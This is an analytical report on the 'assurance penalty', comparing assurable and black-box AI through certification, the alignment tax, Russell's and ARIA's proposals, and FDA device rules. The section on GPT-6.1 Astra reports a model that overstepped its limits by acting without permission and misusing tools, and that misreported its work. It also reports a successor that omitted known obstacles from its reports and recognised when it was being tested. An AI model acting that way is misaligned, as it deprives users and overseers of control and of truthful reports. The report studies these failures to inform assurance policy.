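# Is assurable AI worth more than black-box AI once certification is counted?

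## What is the assurance penalty, and what changes when it is counted in deployable value?

The assurance penalty is the share of economic value lost by using AI systems that engineers can inspect and analyse instead of the large neural networks that now dominate the field. Some critics of deep learning think this penalty is much smaller than benchmark scores suggest, and perhaps negative, because hospitals, airlines and banks cannot easily use a system that nobody can vouch for. Whether these critics are right depends on which systems regulators allow, how well the alternatives perform, and what counts as value.

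A neural network is a program with very many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. No engineer writes the rules that the finished network follows. A black-box system is a trained system, usually a large neural network, whose inner workings nobody understands well enough to derive its behaviour. An assurable system is designed so that people can inspect, analyse or prove the properties that matter. A short list of rules for granting a loan is an easy example. A flight controller with a mathematical proof that its commands stay within fixed limits is a harder one. The proof covers only those limits, so a system can be assurable in one respect and opaque in others.

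The distinction matters most in safety-critical uses, where a failure can injure or kill, such as braking a car, setting a drug dose or landing an aircraft. The people responsible for these uses want assurance, which is confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use, justified by evidence that others can examine. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quantifies this. An assured system shows the harmful behaviour no more than, say, once in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system must act. For computers that control physical machinery, the usual target is below one failure in a billion.

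Testing alone cannot reach that second figure. If a system fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion at 95% confidence, a tester needs about three billion failure-free runs, which would take some 95 years at one run per second. The runs must also resemble real use, and the tests must start over whenever the system is retrained. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want testing to rest on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They also call the most ambitious alternative, "Guaranteed Safe AI" with formal guarantees of safety, speculative. They advise trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards. The strictest kind of guard is a gatekeeper, a trusted checker that lets an untrusted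 system's output take effect only if it meets a formal specification.

Certification is a formal decision by a regulator or authorised body that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. It often draws on assurance, but a system can have one without the other. A regulator may approve a system on test results that would not satisfy Bloomfield and Rushby, and a thoroughly proved system may go uncertified because nobody has paid for the application. The case for a small or negative penalty depends on regulators requiring something close to assurance in the strict sense, since black-box systems could be certified under weaker requirements.

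### From the alignment tax to the assurance penalty

The assurance penalty resembles an older idea in AI safety, the alignment tax. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, define this tax as the extra money, developer time, computing power or loss of performance involved in making sure that an AI system is aligned (that it does what its makers intend), compared with building an unaligned one. It ranges from what they call "No Tax", where alignment doesn't reduce performance and there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to "Max Tax", where aligning the system makes it useless.

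The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting people to pay the tax and reducing it. Contributors to the EA Forum describe the first as persuading individual actors or helping groups to coordinate. The second involves either making existing algorithms easier to align or advancing those that are already easy to align. Moving from black-box to assurable AI falls into this last category.

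The assurance penalty is the counterpart of the alignment tax for such a change of paradigm. The tax usually compares two versions of much the same technology, while the penalty compares two technologies:

assurance penalty = 1 − V(assurable) / V(black box)

V stands for the value each kind of system yields. If the two values are equal, the penalty is zero, as in the "No Tax" case. If the assurable system yields nothing, the penalty is 1, or 100%. If it yields 120 and the black-box system yields 100, the penalty is −0.2, which means that switching to the assurable system increases value by a fifth. The LessWrong entry does not consider negative penalties, and its best case is to lose nothing.

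The penalty cannot exceed 100 per cent as long as neither value is negative, but it can fall without limit because V(black box) is the denominator. If a market excludes black-box systems, V(black box) is zero and the penalty is undefined. If it excludes nearly all of them, an assurable product of little value could have a penalty of minus several thousand per cent. A figure for the penalty therefore means little unless it covers a broad set of uses and is reported with the absolute amounts.

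### Two yardsticks

The answer depends on whether V measures raw capability or deployable value. Raw capability is what a system can do in tests, whether or not anyone would be allowed or willing to deploy it, and benchmark scores are a convenient way to compare it. Deployable value is the economic value a system yields in the uses where it is permitted, insurable and trusted enough to run, minus the cost of meeting those conditions.

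Suppose, as an invented example, that a black-box system scores 90 out of 100 on a benchmark and an assurable one scores 72. There are two markets, each worth 100 to a perfect system, and a system earns in proportion to its score. Regulators let black-box systems serve all of one market but only a tenth of the business in the other. This fraction is called the admission share. The assurable system may serve all of both markets, but it costs more to build and certify.

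| | Black-box system | Assurable system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | 90 | 72 |
| Value in the open market | 90 | 72 |
| Value in the regulated market | 9 | 72 |
| Extra cost of building and certifying | −4 | −24 |
| Deployable value | 95 | 120 |

The assurable system scores 20% lower than the black-box system on benchmarks. The assurance penalty in deployable value is 1 − 120/95, or about −26%, which means the assurable system is worth about 26% more.

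The result flips back easily, though. If the admission share rises from a tenth to about 38%, the two systems tie, and if regulators admit the black-box system everywhere, the penalty is +32%. With the admission share at a tenth, the regulated market has to be worth at least about 60 for the assurable system to come out ahead. A user who can run the black-box system in the open market and the assurable one in the regulated market gets 134 after paying the extra costs of both, more than either system yields alone. This toy version doesn't settle how to count the opened markets properly, but it shows that the admission share deserves at least as much attention as the benchmark gap.

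### GPT-6.1 Astra

A recent case shows that greater capability can fail to produce value even when no regulator is involved. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model that it had been preparing for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that internal tests had found the model better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

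The gain and the fault seem to have been connected. The new model had less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished, and a system that is more persistent when it meets obstacles is also more likely to exceed its limits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Good behaviour in one version also did not guarantee good behaviour in the next. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already released, stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

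OpenAI's model beat its predecessor at hard tasks but earned nothing from public sales, because OpenAI judged it unfit to sell. Since OpenAI made that decision itself, the case cannot show that certification keeps black-box systems from being deployed.

OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. In the meantime, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems after a separate incident with a different model, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout, so withholding GPT-6.1 Astra meant losing, at most, about seven weeks of whatever the update would have added. By OpenAI's own figures, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays, the new model scored 5.2 points above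 GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This is awkward for anyone who expects unreliability to drive developers away from black-box systems, because OpenAI replaced the withheld model with another black-box system in less than two months.

It is less clear whether the remedy worked. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is close to one of the faults that sank GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This weakens the evidence from all such tests, because calculating reliability from failure-free runs assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI is fairly frank about the limits. In a change to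 its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the earlier model, it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Bloomfield and Rushby would agree, and would say that OpenAI has tested its models but not assured them.

GPT-6.2 Astra also shows that a model's raw capability can rise while its usefulness in the same field falls. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the model ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions because of that skill, and it concedes that the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted cybersecurity work. This loss of usefulness is much like the alignment tax, although the restrictions guard against misuse by people more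 than against misalignment. Something similar may be happening with long tasks. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* notes that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. That is safer and slower, but any link to the trouble with GPT-6.1 is a guess.

### Permission, reliability and buyers

A capable AI system can fail to produce value because nobody permits its use, because it is not reliable enough, or because nobody wants to buy it. These problems need different solutions, but people debating the assurance penalty tend to fail to distinguish them.

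A system lacks permission when a law or regulator bars it, even though it might work well. Making the system assurable helps if the regulator objects to a lack of analysable evidence, but not if the rules require something else, such as a human signature on every decision or years of patient data.

GPT-6.1 Astra had a reliability problem. Its developer could have sold it but thought that it did not behave well enough. Analysis gives engineers a better chance of finding faults before release and of putting a bound on how often they occur, but being open to analysis does not by itself make a system reliable. Engineers can understand a simple model completely and still find that it makes too many mistakes.

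Buyers may reject a legal, reliable system because they cannot insure it, because it fits badly with their existing software, or because it costs more than the staff time it saves. Assurance plausibly solves the insurance problem but not the other two, and an expensive certificate makes the cost problem worse.

Removing one obstacle recovers only part of the lost value because the others still apply. In a hypothetical market worth 100, the law permits black-box systems in half the uses, the systems are reliable enough in 60% of those, and half of the remaining customers want to buy. The deployable value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 100, or 15. Removing the legal barrier completely would raise it to 30 if the other two shares held. Crediting certification with the whole missing 85 would overstate that gain of 15 almost sixfold.

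### Whose value?

V can also mean either private or social value. Private value is what the seller of a system earns after costs. Social value adds what buyers gain beyond the price they pay and subtracts harm to people outside the deal, such as a pedestrian hit by a badly controlled car.

The sign of the penalty can depend on whether it is measured in private or social value. Suppose a black-box system earns its seller 100 and does 40 of damage to outsiders that the seller doesn't pay for, while an assurable system earns 80 and does 5 of damage. The private penalty is then 20%. Leaving buyers' gains aside, the social values are 60 (100 − 40) and 75 (80 − 5), so the social penalty is −25%. Society would be better off with the assurable system, but the seller would still build the black-box one. Economists' usual remedies are liability, regulation or subsidy.

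According to the competitiveness argument, developers will switch to assurable AI voluntarily because they can do so without losing ground to rivals. This requires the private penalty to be zero or negative. A negative social penalty by itself supports governments requiring developers to switch or paying them to, in which case someone would still have to pay what Christiano calls the tax.

Competition makes the private test even harder to pass. The table above credited the assurable system with 72 in the open market, as if customers there had no alternative. A firm that switches alone has to sell a product that scores 72 against one that scores 90. If it loses all those customers, its deployable value falls from 120 to 48, and the penalty relative to the black-box seller's 95 is about +49%. The firm could still earn a reasonable profit in the regulated market, as long as black-box systems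 stay out of it.

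## Who says assurable AI could be worth more, and how much do they claim?

People who make the economic case for assurable AI differ in how much they claim. The weakest claim is that benchmark scores make the assurance penalty look larger than it is, because a system can score well and still be unfit for the job. A stronger claim is that the penalty is negative in some fields, such as controlling an electricity grid. The strongest is that it is negative overall, so the economy would gain by replacing black-box AI altogether.

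The best-known proponents of assurable AI do not go so far as to say that it is worth more than black-box AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that black-box AI cannot meet the standards society ought to set, which is different from saying that the alternatives already yield more. A British government programme hoped to beat uncertified systems in at least one field, but it calculated that assurable AI would have no more than about a fifth of the value of unconstrained AI for the first ten years. The writers who come closest to saying that assurable AI is worth more are mostly writing about something other than assurance.

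### Russell's giant birds

In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024), a talk to AI safety researchers, Russell imagines an alternative history of aviation in which, after the Wright brothers, breeders raise larger and larger birds until they have wingspans of 150 to 200 feet and can carry passengers. The breeders then ask the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, to certify the birds. The regulator points out that in all the tests the birds have eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to come back with proof that the birds are safe. The breeders can't provide it because nobody designed the birds.

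Like the breeders, developers of neural networks select systems by results without knowing how they work. Russell says AI companies tell governments that they cannot comply with any rule that requires a high-confidence statement about safety. He replies that this is "a problem caused by the technology direction that the companies have chosen". If the regulator does not relax its rule, even the strongest bird is worth nothing as an airliner, and any aeroplane that passes inspection is worth more.

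In Russell's story, the breeders lobby Congress, which scraps the rules, and the birds go into service. He means this as a warning about regulatory capture, but it also shows a weakness in the economic argument. A negative penalty that depends on a rule lasts only as long as the rule does. Once lawmakers admit the birds everywhere, the breeders can profit while the passengers bear the harm. Russell argues for a rule, and he gives no reason to expect the market to reward developers who would comply without one.

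The analogy also assumes that aeroplanes exist, but Russell's own favoured design is less advanced. In this design, called an "assistance game", a machine must serve a person's interests without knowing exactly what they are, and learns about them from the person's behaviour. He thinks one can prove, under certain assumptions, that people will be happy with the outcome. Researchers had got such a system to help players in Minecraft, but Russell told the same audience that it was too early to throw away ChatGPT and buy one instead.

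### What Russell would build

Russell's broader term for the alternative to black-box AI is "well-founded AI". In the slides for a 2023 lecture, *Safe AI*, he writes that black-box AI is "unlikely to support the level of assurance, transparency, and explainability that we require". A well-founded system would consist of parts with a precise meaning, joined so that engineers could work out the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts. It would run on verified software, which is software proved to do what its specification requires.

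The slides include a small example program for catching people who open many accounts that recommend one another. It is written in a probabilistic programming language, in which the programmer describes how uncertain events come about and the computer works backwards from the data to their likely causes. The program assumes there are about a thousand people, most of them honest. An honest person has one account, and a dishonest one typically has about a hundred. Accounts with the same owner deal with each other more often than strangers' accounts do, and 99% of those dealings lead to a recommendation. Given a record of dealings and recommendations, the computer calculates which accounts probably share an owner.

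An auditor can read each of these assumptions and dispute it. If many honest people have two accounts, for example, the programmer can change a line and anyone can see the effect. A neural network trained on past fraud might well catch more cheats, but it would have no such line for an auditor to dispute. The example shows why Russell thinks well-founded systems are easier to assure, but it doesn't show how well they perform compared with black boxes.

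His statements about value are similarly limited. In the 2024 talk, Russell describes "formal oracles", systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical proof or calculation. Since every step is valid, users get only conclusions that follow from the information they supplied. Russell expects these systems to be reasonably easy to prove safe and says they could still have "enormous economic value". He offers them as an alternative to both shutting AI down and "driving off the cliff".

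Formal oracles could be worth a huge amount and still carry a very large penalty. In the same talk, Russell puts the minimum cash value of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, at about $15 quadrillion. If formal oracles captured a fiftieth of that, they would be worth $300 trillion, several times the world's annual output, and the penalty would be 98%.

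Russell does have evidence for the mild claim that test scores overstate how good black-box systems are. One of his 2023 slides describes a program for the board game Go rated about 5,200, compared with about 3,800 for the human champion. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur rated about 2,300, gave it a nine-stone head start and still beat it by exploiting a blind spot. More recently, Russell has cited Klarna, a payments company that replaced customer service staff with AI and, by his account, reversed the decision six months later because customers were so frustrated. These cases are reasons to expect less value from black boxes, but not to expect more from well-founded systems, because nobody had a well-founded Go program of that strength and Klarna's alternative was human staff.

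### Certification as a source of value

The Klarna example comes from a January 2026 question-and-answer session, which Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises. In that session, Russell repeated the bird story and suggested that training a giant black box may not be a feasible way to build AI, given the guarantees people need. He also argued that certification can itself create wealth.

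Russell gives the Boeing 737 Max as one example. He said Boeing bypassed airworthiness certification to get the aircraft to market quickly, and that the two crashes that followed killed 346 people and cost about $80 billion. Another example is domestic electricity, which caused frequent fires and electrocutions in its early days. Insurers responded by founding Underwriters Laboratories, which tests and certifies electrical products, and Russell thinks electricity would have spread much more slowly without it.

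Both examples support the view that inspection can be worth its cost, but neither involved switching to a less capable technology because inspectors could analyse it. Boeing would have gained from certifying the same aeroplane properly, and Underwriters Laboratories helped sell the same electrical goods by screening out the dangerous ones. The examples support a negative assurance penalty only with the further claim that no inspection regime would be adequate for AI unless black-box systems were replaced.

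Russell's comparison with medicine makes that step harder. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a 2024 report from the United Nations telecommunications agency, quotes him presenting the airworthiness certificate and the clinical trial as models for AI. A clinical trial is mostly a black-box test. Doctors give the drug to some patients but not others and compare the results, and regulators have approved many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood. If AI regulators took medicine as their model, opaque systems could pass.

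Russell's research rests on a hypothesis that, if right, would bring him closer to the boldest claim. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a fellowship that funds his work, he says that an AI system cannot be general-purpose unless it holds knowledge and reasons from it, which he considers a job for probabilistic programming. On this view, well-founded systems might eventually match black boxes on raw capability too, but that depends on future research. His present position is the mild claim, plus the view that assurable systems win by default wherever society insists on guarantees that black boxes cannot give.

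*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell wrote with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others, develops the argument from safety standards in more technical form. It proposes a mathematical model of the world in which the AI will act, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The proposal rests on the idea that people already expect numerical safety guarantees from passenger aircraft and nuclear power stations and should expect them from powerful AI. This argument concerns what society should demand, not whether AI that meets the demand would be worth more or less than AI that doesn't.

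### Alignment that pays for itself

Writers on AI alignment come closer to claiming a general gain from safety. Some of them use the term "alignment windfall", the opposite of an alignment tax, for an investment that a company expects to help align powerful AI and also to improve its own finances within 3 to 12 months. For example, a company might sell a research assistant that splits each literature review into small steps that users can check. These steps make the tool easier to supervise and also easier to sell, because customers who stake their reputations on the results will pay for accuracy.

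*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post from the software company AE Studio, proposes a case better than "No Tax", in which the properties that make a system aligned also make it more capable. Companies would then adopt the safety technique out of self-interest. It also reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

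The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. RLHF began as alignment research, and every leading developer now uses it because it makes models more useful as well as less toxic. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), which the post quotes, found that RLHF improved large models, but models with fewer than about ten billion parameters lost some capability.

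Commenters on the post raised objections that also matter for the assurance penalty. RLHF usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, but a developer could reward helpfulness alone, and one commenter doubted that this would make the model less capable. The same commenter discussed a method in which an AI system thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Also checking whether the action is ethical takes a little longer, which the commenter described as "a small but positive alignment tax". Another commenter pointed out that money spent on alignment is still a tax if the developer could have bought more capability by spending it elsewhere.

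AE Studio replied that RLHF did far more than add a few refusals, and that it accounts for much of the difference between the raw GPT-4 and the version OpenAI released. That is a good reason to think training on human preferences is valuable, but it doesn't show that the safety part of the training pays for itself. It compares the released model with an untuned one that nobody would try to sell, when the right comparison is with the best product a developer could make without the safety work.

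Likewise, the denominator of the assurance penalty should be the value of the most valuable black-box system available. RLHF changes how a neural network behaves but leaves its inner workings as opaque as before, so it raises V(black box) and, other things being equal, makes the assurance penalty larger. RLHF is the best evidence for a negative alignment tax, but it is slight evidence against a negative assurance penalty.

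The post calls the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic" and concedes that a technique can improve capabilities on average without making safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. Rosenblatt (2025), writing on behalf of the same company, AE Studio, is more confident in a later essay, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. Addressing policymakers who associate safety with delay and lost market share, he writes that alignment research is "likely actually key to maintaining a competitive edge". This is about the closest any source here comes to claiming a negative penalty overall, but the claim is about getting AI to do what its makers want. A developer could gain that edge without being able to prove anything about the system.

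### ARIA's plan to beat the baseline

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, made the most concrete claim about assurance. Its programme director David Dalrymple set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The plan would still use neural networks. The most capable models would help build mathematical descriptions of a field, search for proofs and train a controller, which would then run behind a gatekeeper.

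Dalrymple organised the programme around three possible objections. The first is that nobody can write down what safety means in the real world. ARIA planned to answer it with tools that let experts without mathematical training build models and specifications for their own fields. The second is that an AI system that provably meets a specification could not compete economically. To answer this, the programme aimed to train a controller for a significant complex system, at least in simulation, with proven limits on the probability of harm. The controller would have to beat uncertified baselines on both performance and resilience to adverse events. The third is that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway. ARIA hoped to counter this by getting an organisation to put an AI system that provably meets a specification into production.

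A certified controller that beats an uncertified one on performance and resilience has a negative assurance penalty in its own field, provided it doesn't cost too much to build. But Dalrymple summarises the final demonstration as improving on "existing operations", which in a field like grid balancing may be human operators and conventional software. Beating those would show that the new controller is useful. To show a negative assurance penalty, it would also have to beat the best black-box controller anyone could train for the same job.

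The programme also favours fields where scientists already understand the basic processes and can measure them well, according to the selection criteria in Dalrymple's accessible edition of the thesis. The difficulty should come from the number of interacting parts. Suitable fields include electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trial planning and mobile networks, and mastering one should bring benefits of at least hundreds of millions of pounds a year. An early success would therefore be weak evidence about fields such as teaching or legal advice, where the hard part is describing the task.

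Another criterion is a "need for high trust", meaning that unreliability should already be keeping AI out of the field. A grid operator may be legally free to buy a black-box controller but refuse because a blackout would do too much damage. If a proof removes that worry, it creates value without any change in regulation. ARIA has since changed course, but the programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), keeps the idea. It lists "beneficial AI applications we fail to adopt because the trust is not there" among the drawbacks of weak verification.

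### How much value the safe path keeps

Dalrymple also wanted to make it rational for rival AI developers to agree on a safe path. They would use the most powerful AI only inside systems with numerical safety guarantees, until those systems had made the world robust enough to release that AI safely. He thought such an agreement could hold if this took less than 15 years and the safe systems yielded more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. An appendix to his thesis contains the mathematics.

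Let T be the length of the transition in years, and let α₀ be the fraction of mainstream AI's annual value that the safe systems yield during it. After T years the restriction ends and the fraction rises to 1. Since people value money less the later it arrives, Dalrymple multiplies each year's value by a further discount factor γ. He sets γ at 1/1.0533, using the American central bank's interest rate of 5.33% at the time. The fraction of total value that the safe path keeps is then

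α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

The safe path keeps all the discounted value that arrives after the transition, which is a share γᵀ of the total, and a fraction α₀ of the rest. For a ten-year transition, γᵀ is about 0.595. With α₀ at 16.9%, the formula gives 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, so the safe path keeps about 66% of the total discounted value.

Dalrymple marks three points on a chart of T and α₀: how people saw the safe path when he wrote, how they would see it after a successful programme, and what he expected the reality to be after such a programme. In the table, the penalty during the transition is 1 − α₀ and the long-run penalty is 1 − α.

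| | Years (T) | Value kept during transition (α₀) | Penalty during transition | Value kept in the long run (α) | Long-run penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 97% | 23% | 77% |
| Perception after success | 13 | 6% | 94% | 54% | 46% |
| Reality after success | 10 | 16.9% | 83% | 66% | 34% |

The accessible edition rounds the last value of α₀ up to 20%, implying an 80% penalty during the transition. Even if everything went well, Dalrymple expected the safe systems to deliver at most a fifth of the value of unconstrained AI for a decade. The long-run penalty is lower only because the restriction ends.

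The value of assurable AI during the transition has little effect on the long-run total. With T at ten years, raising α₀ from 5% to 20% quadruples what assurable AI earns in that period, but raises α only from about 62% to 68%. Shortening the transition from ten years to eight would raise α as much. The formula assumes that mainstream AI's annual value stays constant. If it grows, more of the total arrives after the transition, and α₀ matters even less.

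Dalrymple also rules out a negative penalty in the model by assuming that α is at most 1, so the safe path can at best equal mainstream AI.

### Why rivals might still agree

In Dalrymple's model, the appeal of safe AI comes from reducing the risk of catastrophe. Two players each choose between safe and mainstream AI. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in an accident that leaves both with nothing, compared with 0.6% for safe AI. If mainstream AI avoids an accident, the winner of the race gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 0.1. With safe AI, the two share the benefits almost equally. A player who chooses safe AI while the other chooses mainstream AI has only a 5% chance of winning.

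These assumptions give the following expected payoffs for a player at the point marked as the reality after success.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose mainstream AI, for instance, each has an even chance of winning the race, so the average prize is 0.55, and halving that for the risk of an accident gives about 0.28. If both choose safety, each gets 0.66, and a player who switched to mainstream AI would get only 0.51. But a player who chooses safety when the rival has chosen mainstream AI gets 0.08, instead of the 0.28 from choosing mainstream AI too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

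Counting the risk of accidents, the safe path is worth more than twice as much to each player as a race, provided both take it. In the terms used earlier, this is a negative social penalty. The advantage comes entirely from the assumed 50% chance of disaster, not from hospitals or airlines accepting certified AI. Dalrymple chose 50% as the "minimally confident" assumption, the one that commits him least to either outcome, and doesn't present it as an estimate from data. If the chance of an accident were below about 34% and the other numbers stayed the same, a player would do better by defecting from an agreement, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

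The game also remains a stag hunt if assurable AI earns nothing for ten years. Under Dalrymple's assumptions, two players who both choose safety get about 0.99α each and a defector gets about 0.475 + 0.05α, so cooperation is stable when α exceeds roughly 51%. A ten-year transition gives an α of 59.5% even with α₀ at zero. Earnings matter more in longer transitions, because the agreement holds for up to about 13 years without them and up to about 18 years with α₀ at 20%.

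In Dalrymple's model, a developer acting alone would have no incentive to choose safe AI even if it were just as valuable as mainstream AI (α = 1, so no penalty). A player who chose safety against a mainstream rival would expect only about 0.10, compared with 0.28 for joining the race. Developers in the model switch only if they can trust their rivals to do the same, whereas the competitiveness argument holds that they will switch by themselves once the penalty disappears.

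The 80% figure needs care because Dalrymple measures α₀ against the profit of unconstrained AI. If regulators and wary customers keep black-box systems out of many uses, those systems deliver less value and the assurance penalty shrinks. If black boxes could deliver only half of their potential value, for example, safe systems worth 16.9% of that potential would be worth about 34% of what black boxes deliver, and the penalty would fall from 83% to 66%. The penalty would turn negative only if black-box AI were shut out of more than four-fifths of its potential value.

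## Does certification keep black-box AI out of medicine?

Certification mostly does not keep black-box AI out of medicine. By September 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had listed 1,614 authorisations for devices that use AI. No American device rule requires a manufacturer to explain how a trained network reaches its answers. Regulators are more cautious about products built on large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and about software that acts without a doctor. Many authorised devices are little used, often for reasons that a better understanding of the software would not change.

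### What a manufacturer has to show

Regulators start from a device's intended use, which states what the product is for, which patients it serves and who acts on its output. The same neural network could be used in a tool that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist and in one that sends patients home before any doctor has seen the scan. Regulators would treat these as separate devices and ask for stronger evidence about the one that works without a doctor.

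Most AI devices reach the American market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), that means the same intended use and either the same technology or differences that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If a device has no predicate and its risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can ask for a new classification, called De Novo. A device classified this way can serve as a predicate for others. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which typically requires independent clinical evidence. The FDA aims to decide on a De Novo request within 150 days of review and on a 510(k) within 90, although the median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance.

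The main evidence for diagnostic software is usually a test on cases whose true diagnosis is known. The manufacturer reports sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software correctly rules out. Anyone can measure both without looking inside the network.

Because retraining a network can change its behaviour unexpectedly, Bloomfield and Rushby would restart the tests each time. The FDA offers a cheaper option, the predetermined change control plan. In the original application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make them and how it will assess their effects. It can then make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain an X-ray reader on images from a new scanner and release the update only if it matches the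 old version's accuracy on a fixed set of cases. IntuitionLabs cites a count of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, of which 30 had such a plan.

American law comes closest to rewarding an understanding of the mechanism in its rules for decision support software, which advises doctors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. For instance, it must not analyse medical images, and the doctor must be able to review the basis of each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A program that shows which guideline it applied to which patient data can therefore be sold without FDA review, while an opaque program giving the same advice may need clearance. The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It no longer intends to enforce the device rules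 against software just for giving a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption saves developers of assurable systems the cost of an application, but developers of black boxes can still enter the same market by applying.

In the European Union, a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a government, certifies all but the lowest-risk medical devices. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will add duties for high-risk systems, including AI devices that need a notified body. Manufacturers will have to document accuracy, provide for human oversight and make their systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. These duties might favour readable models, but they don't require anyone to derive a network's behaviour from its inner workings. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports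 that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### The devices on the FDA's list

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,430 authorisations on the list decided by the end of 2025. 510(k) accounted for 1,376 (96.2%), De Novo for 37 and premarket approval for 17. More than half of the authorisations dated from the last three years.

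| Specialty | Authorisations, 2020–2022 | Authorisations, 2023–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology | 347 | 614 |
| Cardiovascular | 34 | 62 |
| Neurology | 6 | 45 |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 4 | 19 |
| Anaesthesiology | 3 | 18 |
| All others | 12 | 34 |
| Total | 406 | 792 |

The more recent total of 1,614 comes from IntuitionLabs' analysis of the FDA's 4 September 2026 update. It includes 181 decisions from the first half of 2026, three-quarters of them in radiology.

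Lee and Youn attribute radiology's lead to early digitisation, large sets of labelled images, well-defined tasks and equipment makers that could add AI to scanners they already sold. If they are right, data and business conditions explain much of the shortage of devices in other specialties. But they didn't measure these causes, and their data don't rule out some role for regulation.

The FDA's list is not a reliable count of black-box systems. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA compiles it from product codes and public device summaries. It includes many kinds of software, and an updated version of an old product can appear as a new authorisation. Still, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, matured early in medical imaging, so it's safe to say that the FDA has authorised many black-box systems.

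Regulators have often cleared black-box AI for medical use on fairly thin evidence. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 cleared devices in which only 1.6% reported data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes. Manufacturers eventually recalled 5.8% of the devices, mostly for software defects. Bloomfield and Rushby would hardly call this assurance. For most of these products, certification seems to have been easier to obtain than the case for a negative penalty assumes.

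### Where language models stand

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). That seems to conflict with the FDA's clearance in December 2025 of UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the law firm Steptoe, UpDoc's maker calls it the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

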